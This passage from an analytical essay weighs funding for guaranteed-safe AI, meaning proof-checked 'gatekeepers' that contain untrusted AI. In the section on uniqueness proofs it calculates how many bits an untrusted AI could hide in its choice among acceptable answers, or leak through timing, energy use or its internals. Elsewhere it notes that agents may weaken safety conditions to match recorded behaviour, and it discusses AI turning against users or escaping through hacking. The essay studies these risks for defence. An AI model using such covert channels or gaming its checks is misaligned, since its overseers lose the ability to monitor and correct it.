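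These were models from early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. Agarwal and colleagues caught the errors by running each specification on concrete cases, including tricky ones that human competitors had devised to break each other's programs. An AI judge that only read the specifications missed 26 per cent of the failures that this testing found. A check of syntax and types would catch even fewer, because it can't tell whether a specification matches what the user meant (*Beyond Type-checking*, 2026).

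If overseers rely on AI judges for both debates and specifications, one blind spot could affect both. Specifications have an advantage, because people can spend months on one, test it and use it many times, whereas each debate needs a new verdict. But a hostile AI can also spend a long time looking for a flaw in a fixed specification, and people may not put months of work into writing one. *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes that developers already accept AI-written code with little or no review.

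### AI that helps build its own container

The overlap with prosaic methods may be the largest, because developers use those methods to align the AI that now does much of the formal work. The proofs themselves are fairly safe, because the checker rejects invalid ones. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) adds that a proof checker is harder to trick than a set of tests, since a proof must cover every case.

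World models have no comparable check. *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of computer systems can capture a system's essential behaviour and reproduce known bugs, but often misrepresent the system. The agents writing them invent paths that the software can't take, oversimplify processes that run at the same time, or fall back on textbook examples. When the reward depends on matching recorded behaviour, an agent may weaken the safety conditions or adjust the model just enough to fit the recordings. A later proof about the model could then be valid without applying to the real system.

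In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal work without people trusting them blindly, but writes that how much they help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and whether it can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

This dependence has grown. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposed narrow AI assistants that would know the modelling language well and do little else. ARIA now expects general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. If alignment is hard, prosaic methods probably fail on the most capable of those models, and the people building a gatekeeper may not know it. They could use older, weaker models that are easier to trust, but those would draft worse world models.

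Another precaution is to have several AI systems write the same thing independently and compare the results. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested this idea by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The programmers worked independently, but their programs still tended to fail on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues gave the task to AI agents based on 23 models, writing in three programming languages. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial test.

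At least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Programs from different companies' models, and in different languages, often failed on the same inputs. The most common shared mistake was drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them, which many programs did. Others failed because the original specification was ambiguous.

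Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. The vote removed isolated errors but not the mistakes that two members of a group shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly found that voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

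Better models may make this problem worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

Dalrymple's hope that AI systems could outvote a treacherous one depends on the same kind of independence. His example on The Cognitive Revolution has 20 systems, each with a one in 1,000 chance per day of turning against its users. If the failures are independent, a majority will almost never turn at once. But suppose one betrayal in a hundred has a cause that affects all 20 systems, such as a shared flaw in training. The chance of a majority betrayal is then one in 100,000 per day, or about 0.4 per cent per year. Dalrymple thinks that different system prompts (the standing instructions that shape a model's character) would probably provide enough variety,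 and that different underlying models would be even better. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that variety reduces shared failures but leaves many.

### Who would pay for it?

Even a perfect gatekeeper helps only if developers install it. Dung and Mai illustrate the safety tax with a proposal to build only AI systems as weak as those of 2010, which would be safe but which too many people would have reasons to ignore. A gatekeeper's tax is smaller but still high, because a developer who used AI only behind a gatekeeper would be limited to the parts of the economy that Dalrymple thinks a gatekeeper could handle, which make up 5 to 12 per cent of GDP.

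The tax should fall over time, because people could reuse a world model and a specification with each new AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that proofs could make cooperation easier, since rivals could check each other's guarantees without trusting each other or revealing commercial secrets. If so, the approach would remove part of the obstacle to its own adoption. But someone has to develop the tools first, and the rivals have to want an agreement.

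From 2022 to 2025, Dalrymple assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would eventually adopt his method or an equivalent one. He dropped this assumption after Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had a large project to end its dependence on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argues that Chinese leaders have little reason to agree to a slowdown if they think the project can succeed. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and ARIA now concentrates on making society more resilient.

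Dalrymple adds that agreement would be easy if everyone believed that the chance of catastrophe was 50 per cent or more. He thinks a serious warning other than people misusing AI could still change minds. Adoption is therefore most likely if alignment is hard and looks hard. If dangerous models behave well until late, developers will see little reason to adopt guaranteed-safe AI.

A race would threaten every slow or expensive safety method, not only gatekeepers. Developers in a hurry could also skip long debates or ignore a worrying interpretability result. They would keep the quick, inexpensive training methods, but those probably aren't enough if alignment is hard.

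### Adding a common cause to the model

We can add the common-cause probability c to the model in the way that Littlewood and Rushby add C. With probability c, a hard world ends in catastrophe however people divide their effort. With probability 1 − c, the earlier formula applies. If guaranteed-safe AI arrives in time, the hard world's part of the risk becomes

p × [c + (1 − c) × exp(−0.3 − 0.7x)]

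The first term inside the brackets doesn't depend on x, so only the second affects the best share. A hard world therefore counts 1 − c times as much as before, and the new threshold odds for funding any formal work are the old odds divided by 1 − c. The original threshold of 21 per cent equals odds of 0.27. With c at 0.5, the odds double to 0.54, which is a probability of 35 per cent.

| Common-cause probability (c) | Threshold for p if d = 1 | if d = 0.7 | if d = 0.5 |
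|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 32% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 38% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 49% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 71% | 83% |

When delivery is certain, a c of 0.5 also lowers the best share by 20 percentage points, or to zero if it was below 20 per cent. At a p of 40 per cent, the best share falls from 26 to 6 per cent. At a p of 25 per cent, it reaches zero once c passes 0.19.

The estimate of c shouldn't count work that arrives late, which the delivery probability d already covers, or worlds where AI is too powerful for any container, which p leaves out. The remaining causes of failure are races that rule out every slow or expensive method, shared mistakes about what is dangerous, and misaligned AI assistants that spoil all research, including the automated work on prosaic methods. Suppose these have probabilities of 30, 10 and 15 per cent in a hard world. If they are independent, the chance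 of at least one is 46 per cent. These figures are guesses, and anything from 0.2 to 0.7 seems defensible for c, with a middle value of about 0.5.

A problem that affects only the gatekeeper weakens the case for formal work more than an equally likely problem that affects every method. Suppose d is 0.7 and there is a 30 per cent chance that a race rules out all the methods that might have worked. Then c is 0.3, and the threshold for p rises from 32 to 41 per cent. Suppose instead there is a 30 per cent chance that developers reject only the gatekeeper, because the safety tax is high for proofs and low for everything else. The other methods keep their value, but the chance that a gatekeeper is both ready and in use falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and the threshold rises to 51 per cent.

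AI assistance affects both d and c. Suppose that d is 0.4 and c is 0.3 without AI drafts, and that d is 0.7 and c is 0.5 with them. The threshold for p falls from 74 to 49 per cent, so the gain in speed outweighs the loss of independence. With these numbers, AI drafts would weaken the case only if they pushed c above about 0.83. Teams building gatekeepers should therefore use AI assistants but put a lot of effort into auditing what the assistants write.

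Reducing c could also do more good than getting the effort share exactly right. If p is 25 per cent, c is 0.5 and formal work is certain to deliver, giving it its present 5 per cent of effort instead of nothing raises the risk in the moderate and hard worlds from 25.5 to 25.7 per cent. Lowering c from 0.5 to 0.4, for example through an agreement that made costly safety methods easier to adopt, would cut the risk by 0.7 points, about three times the size of that increase.

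## What is it worth if it delivers only part of its aim?

In the model so far, work on guaranteed-safe AI achieves nothing unless people finish a gatekeeper that can contain dangerous AI. But researchers who never contain a superintelligence might still produce a firewall that nobody can hack, or a way for two governments to check each other's data centres.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes such products part of the case for funding and calls for an "anytime" portfolio of safety research. In computing, an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it. An anytime portfolio would likewise offer the best protection available whenever danger arrived.

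Hatfield-Dodds replied that it would be great to improve the sorry state of software security, and that AI might make this affordable, but that "it's not really an AI safety agenda", though he added that it could be part of one. He explained this reservation in a 2024 talk. He likes the idea of AI writing verified tools, but doubts that they will match machine learning at the things it does best. He expects people to keep using learned systems for those jobs, so someone will still have to deal with the risks. He also doesn't think developers can stay safe by building only tools, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out.

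A funder can focus on how much each product would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, and whether someone else would pay for it, without settling what counts as an AI safety agenda.

### Verified software and hardware

An AI that wanted to escape its developers' control would probably have to break into other computers, and so would a spy who wanted to steal the AI. *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk?*, an older forum post, calls hacking one of the main ways an early general AI could gain power. It adds that every security hole exists because someone created it.

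Ammann prefers proofs to AI that finds and fixes bugs, since the same AI can find bugs for attackers. In its 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA argues that attackers now have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders must close them all. A program proved to do only what its specification allows has no unintended behaviour for attackers to exploit.

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this idea in a programme called HACMS. The programme's formally verified software held up against expert attackers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But verifying the 9,300 lines of code in one component, the seL4 operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years.

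AI has changed how much effort formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They are about compiled code, the instructions the machine runs, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

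Attackers don't always need a flaw in the code. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve methods such as phishing or a compromised supplier. A capable AI would probably be good at deceiving people, so more secure software might just lead it to use deception instead. Attackers can also target the hardware beneath verified software. Chip makers often describe a processor's behaviour only in prose, in documents hundreds of pages long, and the ambiguities come to light when two chips behave differently. An AI with legitimate access to its developer's systems may not need to hack anything.

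The clearest link between security and alignment is theft. One commenter on Ammann's post imagines a developer whose AI behaves well enough to help slow a dangerous race, and a rival state that steals a copy and uses it to speed the race up. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI*, Holden Karnofsky argues that every good future relies on strong information security, and Sella Nevo explains why a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are so valuable to steal. Security of this kind would be useful even in a moderate world, where prosaic methods succeed but a thief could undo the benefit.

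### Protected infrastructure

In late 2025 Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall as the first demonstration. He explained in an interview with ARIA that power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires and now often send them over the internet. Ammann expects that protecting such systems would limit the damage a rogue AI or a human attacker could do, and so preserve society's ability to make sensible decisions about AI.

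The firewall would help against an attacker who wants to cause a blackout. It would do less against an AI seeking control for itself, because that AI would need electricity and might have reason to keep the grid running. The benefit also depends on utilities installing the firewall and configuring it properly.

To defend against biological attacks, Dalrymple has moved away from proving that a stretch of DNA is harmless. On The Cognitive Revolution, he instead imagines a factory, run by a superintelligent AI, whose robots provably make only protective masks, or only more factories of the same kind. The proof would let people use a powerful AI without worrying that it was secretly building drones. People would still have to pay for the factories and distribute the masks before a pathogen spread, which the proof would not help them do.

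### Proofs for people who distrust each other

Suppose two countries agree that neither will train an AI with more than a certain amount of computing power. If each relies on the other's test results, it has to trust the people who ran the tests or ask for commercial and military secrets. Ammann proposes that each country's computers produce a certificate that the other can check. The certificate could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, to confirm that the country stayed within the limit and disclose nothing else.

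Dickson objects that a proof applies to a description of a machine, and nobody can easily tell whether the physical machine matches it. The machine might have a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect. In response, Ammann proposes attaching the certificate to the machine with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. That hardware has to be trustworthy too, and it doesn't cover computers that a country hasn't declared. Ammann's 2026 thesis lists transferring proofs between organisations as an open challenge, because a proof is useful only to people who are willing to act on it.

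The political demand may also have changed. Dalrymple has given up on a general slowdown, but thinks the United States and China could still agree to offer their most powerful models only to vetted organisations. He also hopes well-behaved AI systems will use proofs to cooperate against rogue ones. A proof that an AI's software is secure would make such cooperation safer, although it wouldn't show what the AI will do next.

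### What a uniqueness proof prevents

A gatekeeper is useful only for tasks that people can specify. In early 2025, a commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis asked Ammann how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be covered if the plan was simply to limit such an AI to tasks with proofs of soundness and uniqueness.

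A uniqueness proof stops an AI from hiding a message in its choice among acceptable answers. With k acceptable answers, the choice can carry log₂(k) bits of information. Suppose a mask has a million acceptable designs that differ only in tiny surface details. Each design can then carry about 20 bits, so a thousand such designs can carry 20,000 bits, or about a page of text. The AI could use that page to give instructions to another AI or to try to manipulate an engineer.

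If each problem has only one answer, the AI can send only one bit per problem, so a thousand problems allow at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. Another commenter suggested assuming that no message below a certain number of bits can harm people, and limiting the AI's use accordingly. Nobody knows the right number, and it probably depends on how quickly the bits are sent, since 1,000 bits in a minute could do more harm than 1,000 bits in a year.

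Information can still leak through how long the AI takes to answer or how much energy it uses. Its operators could hide the timing by releasing every answer on a fixed schedule. Interpretability is a less obvious leak, because a researcher who looks inside the network might read a message that the AI put there. Even a unique answer may be harmful if the specification is wrong, although the AI had no chance to pick a worse one. That protection disappears if the AI helped to choose the tie-breaking rules, since it could use them to determine the answer.

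Dalrymple's July 2026 estimate of 5 to 12 per cent of GDP answers the commenter's question. With world output at roughly $120 trillion a year, that would be $6–14 trillion. He gave this as a personal estimate, without a published method, and called the restriction severe.

The figure applies to the strictest version of the approach. A grid controller has many acceptable settings and could still have a useful safety proof. Ammann also argues that a single workflow could produce many narrow applications, which together would cover a lot. But even many such applications would not cover work that nobody can write a specification for.

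Restricting AI in a tenth of the economy also doesn't remove a tenth of the risk, because a catastrophe can still start in the rest if developers use unrestricted AI there. The restriction would contain dangerous AI only if nearly everyone accepted it, and that would be full success. With less acceptance, its main use is to get protective work, such as mask designs, from an AI that nobody trusts. The narrow coverage may matter less for that use. Dalrymple calls it "spookily fortunate" that many well-defined problems lie in critical infrastructure, where reliability is most important.

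### What would the market supply anyway?

Companies have strong reasons to buy secure software, especially now that AI is so good at breaking it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own code. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems. The restriction couldn't keep such abilities scarce for long, because an OpenAI model already on general release had comparable skill, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026).

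Dina (2026) reports in *Corma Series A* that Corma, which sells AI for cyber-defence, raised $125 million at a $1 billion valuation three months after it emerged from secrecy. Demand from America's largest companies was surging, and Corma's chief executive called finding enough capacity one of its hardest problems.

That money is for defence in general, but formal verification is attracting investment too. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that a company founded in early 2026 raised $70 million in its first large round to build tools that check code and produce proofs. The round is more than twice the middle estimate of a year's spending on all guaranteed-safe AI, and nearly as large as ARIA's whole programme. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) mentions that Amazon's cloud division employs the creator of the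 Lean proof assistant as a vice-president.

Commercial and safety funding overlap. &Truth says its investors included leaders in AI safety, though it hasn't named them. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round, has backed Sequent, a London start-up whose AI searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that Sequent raised $2.2 million.

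Customers will readily pay for a proof when they can state what they want and would bear the loss themselves. Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) reports that Sequent will start with smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Smart contracts meet both conditions, because their rules are fairly precise and their owners lose money at once if there is a bug.

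Commercial software development might make many proofs unnecessary. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* suggests that AI could eventually write code with almost no vulnerabilities as part of ordinary development. Verified code would still give stronger assurance against a superhuman attacker, but its advantage over ordinary code would be smaller.

ARIA applied this kind of reasoning when it cancelled its machine-learning call and left those skills to general models. But it was still recruiting teams to build verified security software this autumn, with a deadline at the end of October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA's best defence is that security is partly a public good. It values a robust solution to attacks on code at a trillion pounds a year or more worldwide, but most of that benefit would go to people who never paid for the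 proofs, such as the users of a shared library, who may number in the millions.

Customers are even less likely to buy a specification of catastrophic harm. A drug company might pay for proof that its laboratory software follows the company's rules. It has much less reason to pay for a formal description of everything the laboratory must never release, because most of the damage would fall on others. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove this problem. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that the head of Claude Code at Anthropic had an AI formalise a piece of software with a couple of short prompts, and got 16 sets of fixes. They call this excellent bug-finding, but say that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, and that the difficulty has moved to specification and modelling. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest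 in this conclusion, but earlier experience with specifications supports it.

| Product | Who has a reason to pay | What alignment money could add |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search and secure code | AI companies, cloud providers, banks | Little, except for shared code without a customer |
| Secure storage of AI models | AI companies that fear theft | Protection against an AI already inside the network |
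| Controllers for infrastructure | Operators who want to cut costs | Limits on rare failures that would harm a whole society |
| Checks between rival countries | Governments, once they want an agreement | Working methods before an agreement exists |
| Specifications of catastrophic harm | Hardly anyone | Most of the work |

The market will largely supply the container itself. Dalrymple calls it "the easy part". The highest level on RAND's scale of security for AI models is out of reach today, but he expects companies to reach it within a few years because they fear espionage. He thinks getting useful work out of the container safely is harder, which requires a world model and a specification. ARIA's social-science research on who should set the specifications also has no obvious buyer.

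### A small share with no gatekeeper

A variation on the model shows when partial products justify some effort by themselves. Suppose 30 per cent of AI catastrophes would require a person or an AI to break into a computer system, and a third of those break-ins would exploit flawed code. The 30 per cent is a guess, and the one-third share comes from ARIA's figure for the cost of attacks. Verified software could then prevent at most a tenth of AI catastrophes.

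Suppose also that early returns are steep, so that an effort share of x prevents a fraction 1 − exp(−20x) of that tenth. A 5 per cent share would prevent 63 per cent of it. Finally, set the delivery probability d to zero, so that no gatekeeper ever arrives. The probability of catastrophe is

R(x) = [(1−p)·exp(−3(1−x)) + p·exp(−0.3(1−x))] × [1 − 0.1·(1 − exp(−20x))]

With p at 25 per cent, the results are:

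| Effort share | Risk if only a gatekeeper counts | Risk with partial products |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| 2% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| 5% | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| 10% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| 20% | 26.5% | 23.9% |

The best share of research effort is about 5 per cent, even though the main project is certain to fail. Taking that effort from other methods adds 0.9 percentage points of risk, but verified software removes 1.5. Larger shares soon become worse than none, because there is little risk left that the partial products can prevent.

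The result depends on a small share of research effort preventing many of the relevant catastrophes. If a 5 per cent share prevented less than about 31 per cent of them, the best share would be zero. If half of the attackers whom verified software stopped found another way in, the best share would fall to about 1.4 per cent.

The best share depends just as much on what companies would do without alignment money. If they would prevent half of that tenth anyway, the best share falls to about 1.6 per cent, and a 5 per cent share becomes slightly worse than none. If they would prevent more than about 65 per cent of it, the best share is zero. Partial success is therefore a weak reason to spend alignment money on code that banks and cloud providers will pay to verify. It could justify spending a few per cent on specifications and shared code that they won't pay for, provided that this work lowers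 risk as quickly as the example assumes.

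## When should funders and researchers change their bet?

ARIA changed its plans for Safeguarded AI several times between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, and published its reasons. Those decisions help show which kinds of evidence should lead funders to move money, and where they should move it.

### ARIA changes course

The original plan required a team to adapt frontier models to the gatekeeper workflow. In June 2025 ARIA offered £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to a single non-profit that would do this until the end of 2027. Bidders had until 1 October to submit 30 to 50 pages, with up to 40 on governance, security and finance and up to 10 on the research. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders.

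With applications about to close, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably reject every bid. In an interview with ARIA, he recalls that he hadn't thought of ending the competition until the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed on a call soon afterwards. ARIA explained the decision publicly on 28 November and moved the £18 million to tooling.

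Dalrymple's reason was that general models would soon acquire many of the abilities he had wanted the team to develop. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. The call for proposals had partly anticipated this by asking bidders to measure what off-the-shelf tools could already do, and to forecast how general AI progress and their own work would each change their results.

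This evidence lowered the value of only one piece of work within the approach. Suppose the new team would have produced the abilities in 18 months. If general models acquire them in 12 months, which is close to what Dalrymple was betting on, the £18 million buys nothing. If general models take 24 months, the money brings delivery forward by six months. With the date ranges used earlier, that would raise d by 0.06 to 0.10, provided nothing else was delaying delivery.

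When AI is improving quickly, funding tools is safer than funding specialised models, because better general models make proof databases and review tools more useful and specialised models less useful. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train their models on ARIA's open-source tools, because the companies want hard new tasks. The companies would then pay to develop the skills that ARIA had planned to fund.

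The second change concerned physical applications, such as power grids and supply chains. ARIA (2024) had planned to spend £5.4 million on a first round of projects and £8.4 million on a second about a year later, but it dropped the second round early in 2026. The projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chatbot. ARIA concluded that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If a dangerous model is openly available, a careful company can put a gatekeeper around its own copy, but other people can still use the model without one.

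Ammann then took over from Dalrymple as director. With agreement on gatekeepers looking less likely, Ammann built the May 2026 thesis around societal resilience instead, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had already given two reasons for that choice in November: there was less time to have an effect, and people find out sooner in information technology whether something works.

| Change | ARIA's reason | Input to the allocation |
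|---|---|---|
| £18m moves from machine learning to tooling | General models will supply the abilities | Extra effort on this part is worth less; d may rise |
| No second round of physical applications | Dangerous AI is openly available | c rises |
| Turn to cybersecurity and resilience | Less time, and less hope of agreement on gatekeepers | Lower chance that a gatekeeper is ready and in use; partial products matter more |

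None of these reasons involves a lower p. Dalrymple did become much more optimistic about alignment, but in Ammann's thesis, whether frontier models will stay steerable is still an open question. The pivot is not a sign that ARIA now thinks alignment is easy.

Work with general models has since given the first decision some support. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, describes how the non-profit that develops Lean used general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving to rewrite the compression library zlib. The AI also helped prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

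Dei Vilkinsons runs HASH, a start-up that leads ARIA's work on how people and AI review formal models together. Vilkinsons accepts that people no longer need specially trained models to use the tools, but HASH still thinks machine learning for world modelling matters and has kept investing in it since ARIA stepped back. This is a serious reservation, because zlib and METR's tests are mainly evidence about software. ARIA may have been right that general models would learn to write proofs, but too quick to assume they would also learn to model something like a factory.

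The turn to cybersecurity has a different weakness. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, told Dalrymple that he was impressed by proofs that one Amazon customer can't break into another's part of the cloud, but struggled to see how more and more such proofs could add up to safety for a whole society. Dalrymple replied that rogue AI would at present do most of its damage through cyberattacks, which, unusually, are fundamentally possible to defend against. That is a good reason to secure software now, but it doesn't restore the original reason for formal work, which was to get useful output from an AI that nobody could trust.

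### Paying for information

A small early stake can be right even when a large one is not. Suppose p is 25 per cent and formal work has a 40 per cent chance of being ready in time. If it is ready, its rate in the hard world is 2, as in an earlier example. A funder who has to choose one share for the whole period should choose zero.

Now suppose a pilot that uses 2 per cent of all effort would reveal whether the work will be ready. If the answer is yes, the funder raises the total share to 25 per cent, which is close to the best share in that case. If the answer is no, all the remaining effort goes to the other methods. The risks in the moderate and hard worlds are:

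| Plan | If ready (40%) | If not ready (60%) | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal work | 22.3% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| 25% share from the start | 19.6% | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| 2% pilot, then decide | 19.6% | 22.6% | 21.4% |

The pilot wastes about 0.3 percentage points if the answer is no, but makes it possible to gain 2.6 if the answer is yes. The large bet does worse than no bet because it usually takes a quarter of the field away from other methods without any benefit.

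Real pilots are less reliable. If this one were right 80 per cent of the time, and the funder adjusted the later share accordingly, expected risk would be 22.0 per cent. At 70 per cent accuracy, there would be almost no gain. So a pilot has to test whatever is most in doubt. A funder would learn very little about d from another demonstration that AI can prove theorems, but could learn a lot from an attempt to write a world model that outside engineers accept.

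Pilots also use up time. If this one took a third of the period, the funder would have to give formal work about 35 per cent of effort in the remaining two thirds to reach the same total, and few fields could hire that fast.

ARIA staged its machine-learning bet in much this way. Before committing the £18 million, it planned to fund only the preparation of detailed proposals. ARIA (2025) expected each team to need one or two full-time people, so this stage came to at most about three person-years of work. The deciding information came from frontier models rather than the proposals, so the first stage was useful mainly because it kept the £18 million uncommitted until then. But the bidders had already planned a new organisation and looked for matching funds, and strong teams may be warier of the next such competition as a result.

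The cybersecurity projects have much shorter stages. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. These attacks should be informative, because a successful one would expose an assumption that the proof had missed. ARIA reviews new proposals every quarter and may fund none of them. But eight-week cycles suit software better than a power grid, where modellers might need a year to show anything. A funder who insisted on quick results everywhere would end up with a portfolio of software projects, regardless of the evidence about risk.

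### What can wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) says we are nearsighted about the future. People who start early may choose the wrong problem or approach, do something that others would have done anyway, or work without tools that later make the job easier. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning work is a good example of work that others were likely to do anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

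Ord also gives reasons to start early. An early change of direction does more good because there is further to go. People trained early can use their training for longer, and early recruits have more time to recruit others. Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage must be finished before the next can begin, so adding people later can't make up for a late start.

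ARIA's plans had considerable serial depth. Under the June 2025 call, the theorists were to hand over a full specification of the modelling language in September 2026, and the software teams were to finish implementing it in August or September 2027. Teams working on applications were to deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027, which left them only three or four months with the finished tools. Starting the theory in 2024 therefore made sense, even though AI would be much better at mathematics two years later. Ord is less sure about serial depth than about the other effects, and notes that examples from business suggest a lead of a couple of years at most.

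Work should wait if AI will soon make it much faster and the delay does no harm. Suppose a proof library would take a team 12 months to build now, but only one month if they start 18 months from now, with better AI. Waiting saves 11 months of work and delays the library by seven months. If nobody needs it for 20 months, the team should do something else first. Now suppose a regulator takes two years to approve a new kind of controller, however good the AI is. Waiting 18 months to apply saves no time and delays approval by 18 months.

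Much of the work on specifications resembles the second case. Engineers need at least a year of measurements to see how a grid behaves in every season. The people who depend on the grid must agree which failures they would accept for lower bills, and AI can inform that decision but has no authority to make it. Auditors need to practice on small models before they approve a large one. ARIA's social-science projects are therefore a better early investment than their small role in the mathematics might suggest.

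It is often hard to predict which technical work AI will make easy. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the formal methods company Galois, proposes benchmarks to separate the areas of verification where AI improves through scale alone from those where it needs new supporting tools. Funders could wait in the first kind of area and start early in the second.

How long to wait also depends on when dangerous AI will arrive, and informed people disagree about that by decades. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years of June 2026. If it does, and Dalrymple's forecast for formal work is right, d is between 0.3 and 0.5. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80 per cent range from three years to a hundred. On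 that view, if Dalrymple's forecast is right, d is at least 0.5, because formal work would be ready by 2032 and half of the probability falls after 2038.

Ord advises people to plan for the whole range of possible arrival dates rather than pick one. Foundational research, new fields and PhDs achieve little within three years but can be extremely valuable over fifteen. He suspects that people already working on AI safety are close to betting on an early arrival, rather than just hedging against it. ARIA's current mix of projects fits his advice fairly well. Its cybersecurity projects could be useful even if dangerous AI comes soon, while its theory of world models will matter mostly if dangerous AI comes late.

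### People move more slowly than money

ARIA could redirect £18 million after a few conversations, but the researchers it funds can't acquire new expertise as quickly. At least nine of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists use terms from category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate and combine, in their titles. Seven of the 22 have closed, so some of these researchers may now be deciding what to do next.

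A funder compares the average value of work in each field, but a researcher should compare the value of their own work in each. With the model's original rates, a p of 25 per cent and a d of 0.5, an extra unit of effort does about twice as much good in the other methods as in formal work. Suppose a typical researcher contributes 1 unit of value per year in interpretability and 0.5 in formal work. A category theorist who would be only a third as productive as that in interpretability would contribute 0.33 there, but 0.5 by staying in formal work. A machine-learning engineer who would be a third as productive as is typical in formal work would contribute 0.17 there, but 1 in interpretability. Given the same evidence about risk, the theorist should therefore stay in formal work and the engineer should choose interpretability.

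Time spent retraining can change the answer. If the theorist would be a third as productive for two years and fully productive afterwards, moving contributes more than staying as long as the work can still matter for more than about two years and eight months. With ten years left, the theorist would contribute the equivalent of 8.7 fully productive years in the new field by moving and 5 by staying. These assumptions about retraining are optimistic, but they show why a young mathematician who expects slow AI progress might leave formal work while an older colleague who expects fast progress stays.

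Funders should take this into account when they cut a programme. If ARIA had ended its theory grants abruptly, some of the mathematicians would have gone back to unrelated work, and a later funder might have needed years to assemble a similar group. ARIA instead left the tooling contracts unchanged, let the first physical applications run to their scheduled end and considered extending the best of them. A funder who may later want a 25 per cent share needs people who already know the subject, which can justify paying a few salaries even when the model's best share is zero.

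### Signs for p, d and c

A funder can decide in advance which events would change the share of its funding that goes to guaranteed-safe AI. This makes it harder to explain away bad news or to treat every impressive result as a reason to spend more.

| Sign | Input | Share for formal work |
|---|---|---|
| AI runs a physical system in the open under a guarantee, and measurements stay within the world model's bounds | d rises | Up |
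| ARIA's first tools arrive a year late | d falls | Down |
| Alignment methods that worked on one generation of models fail on the next, while containers still hold | p rises | Up |
| Alignment methods keep working on models more capable than their overseers, in tasks people can't check directly | p falls | Down |
| A leading developer accepts a large cost because of a safety result | c falls | Up |
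| AI assistants and AI judges keep missing the same errors in specifications | c rises | Down |

Evidence about d deserves the most attention at present. A new result that is three times as likely in a hard world as in a moderate one would raise p from 25 to 50 per cent. That would raise the best share from 6 to 38 per cent if delivery were certain, but only from zero to about 1 per cent with d at 0.5. If formal work has a rate of 2 when it arrives, raising d from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the best share from zero to 14 per cent with no change in p.

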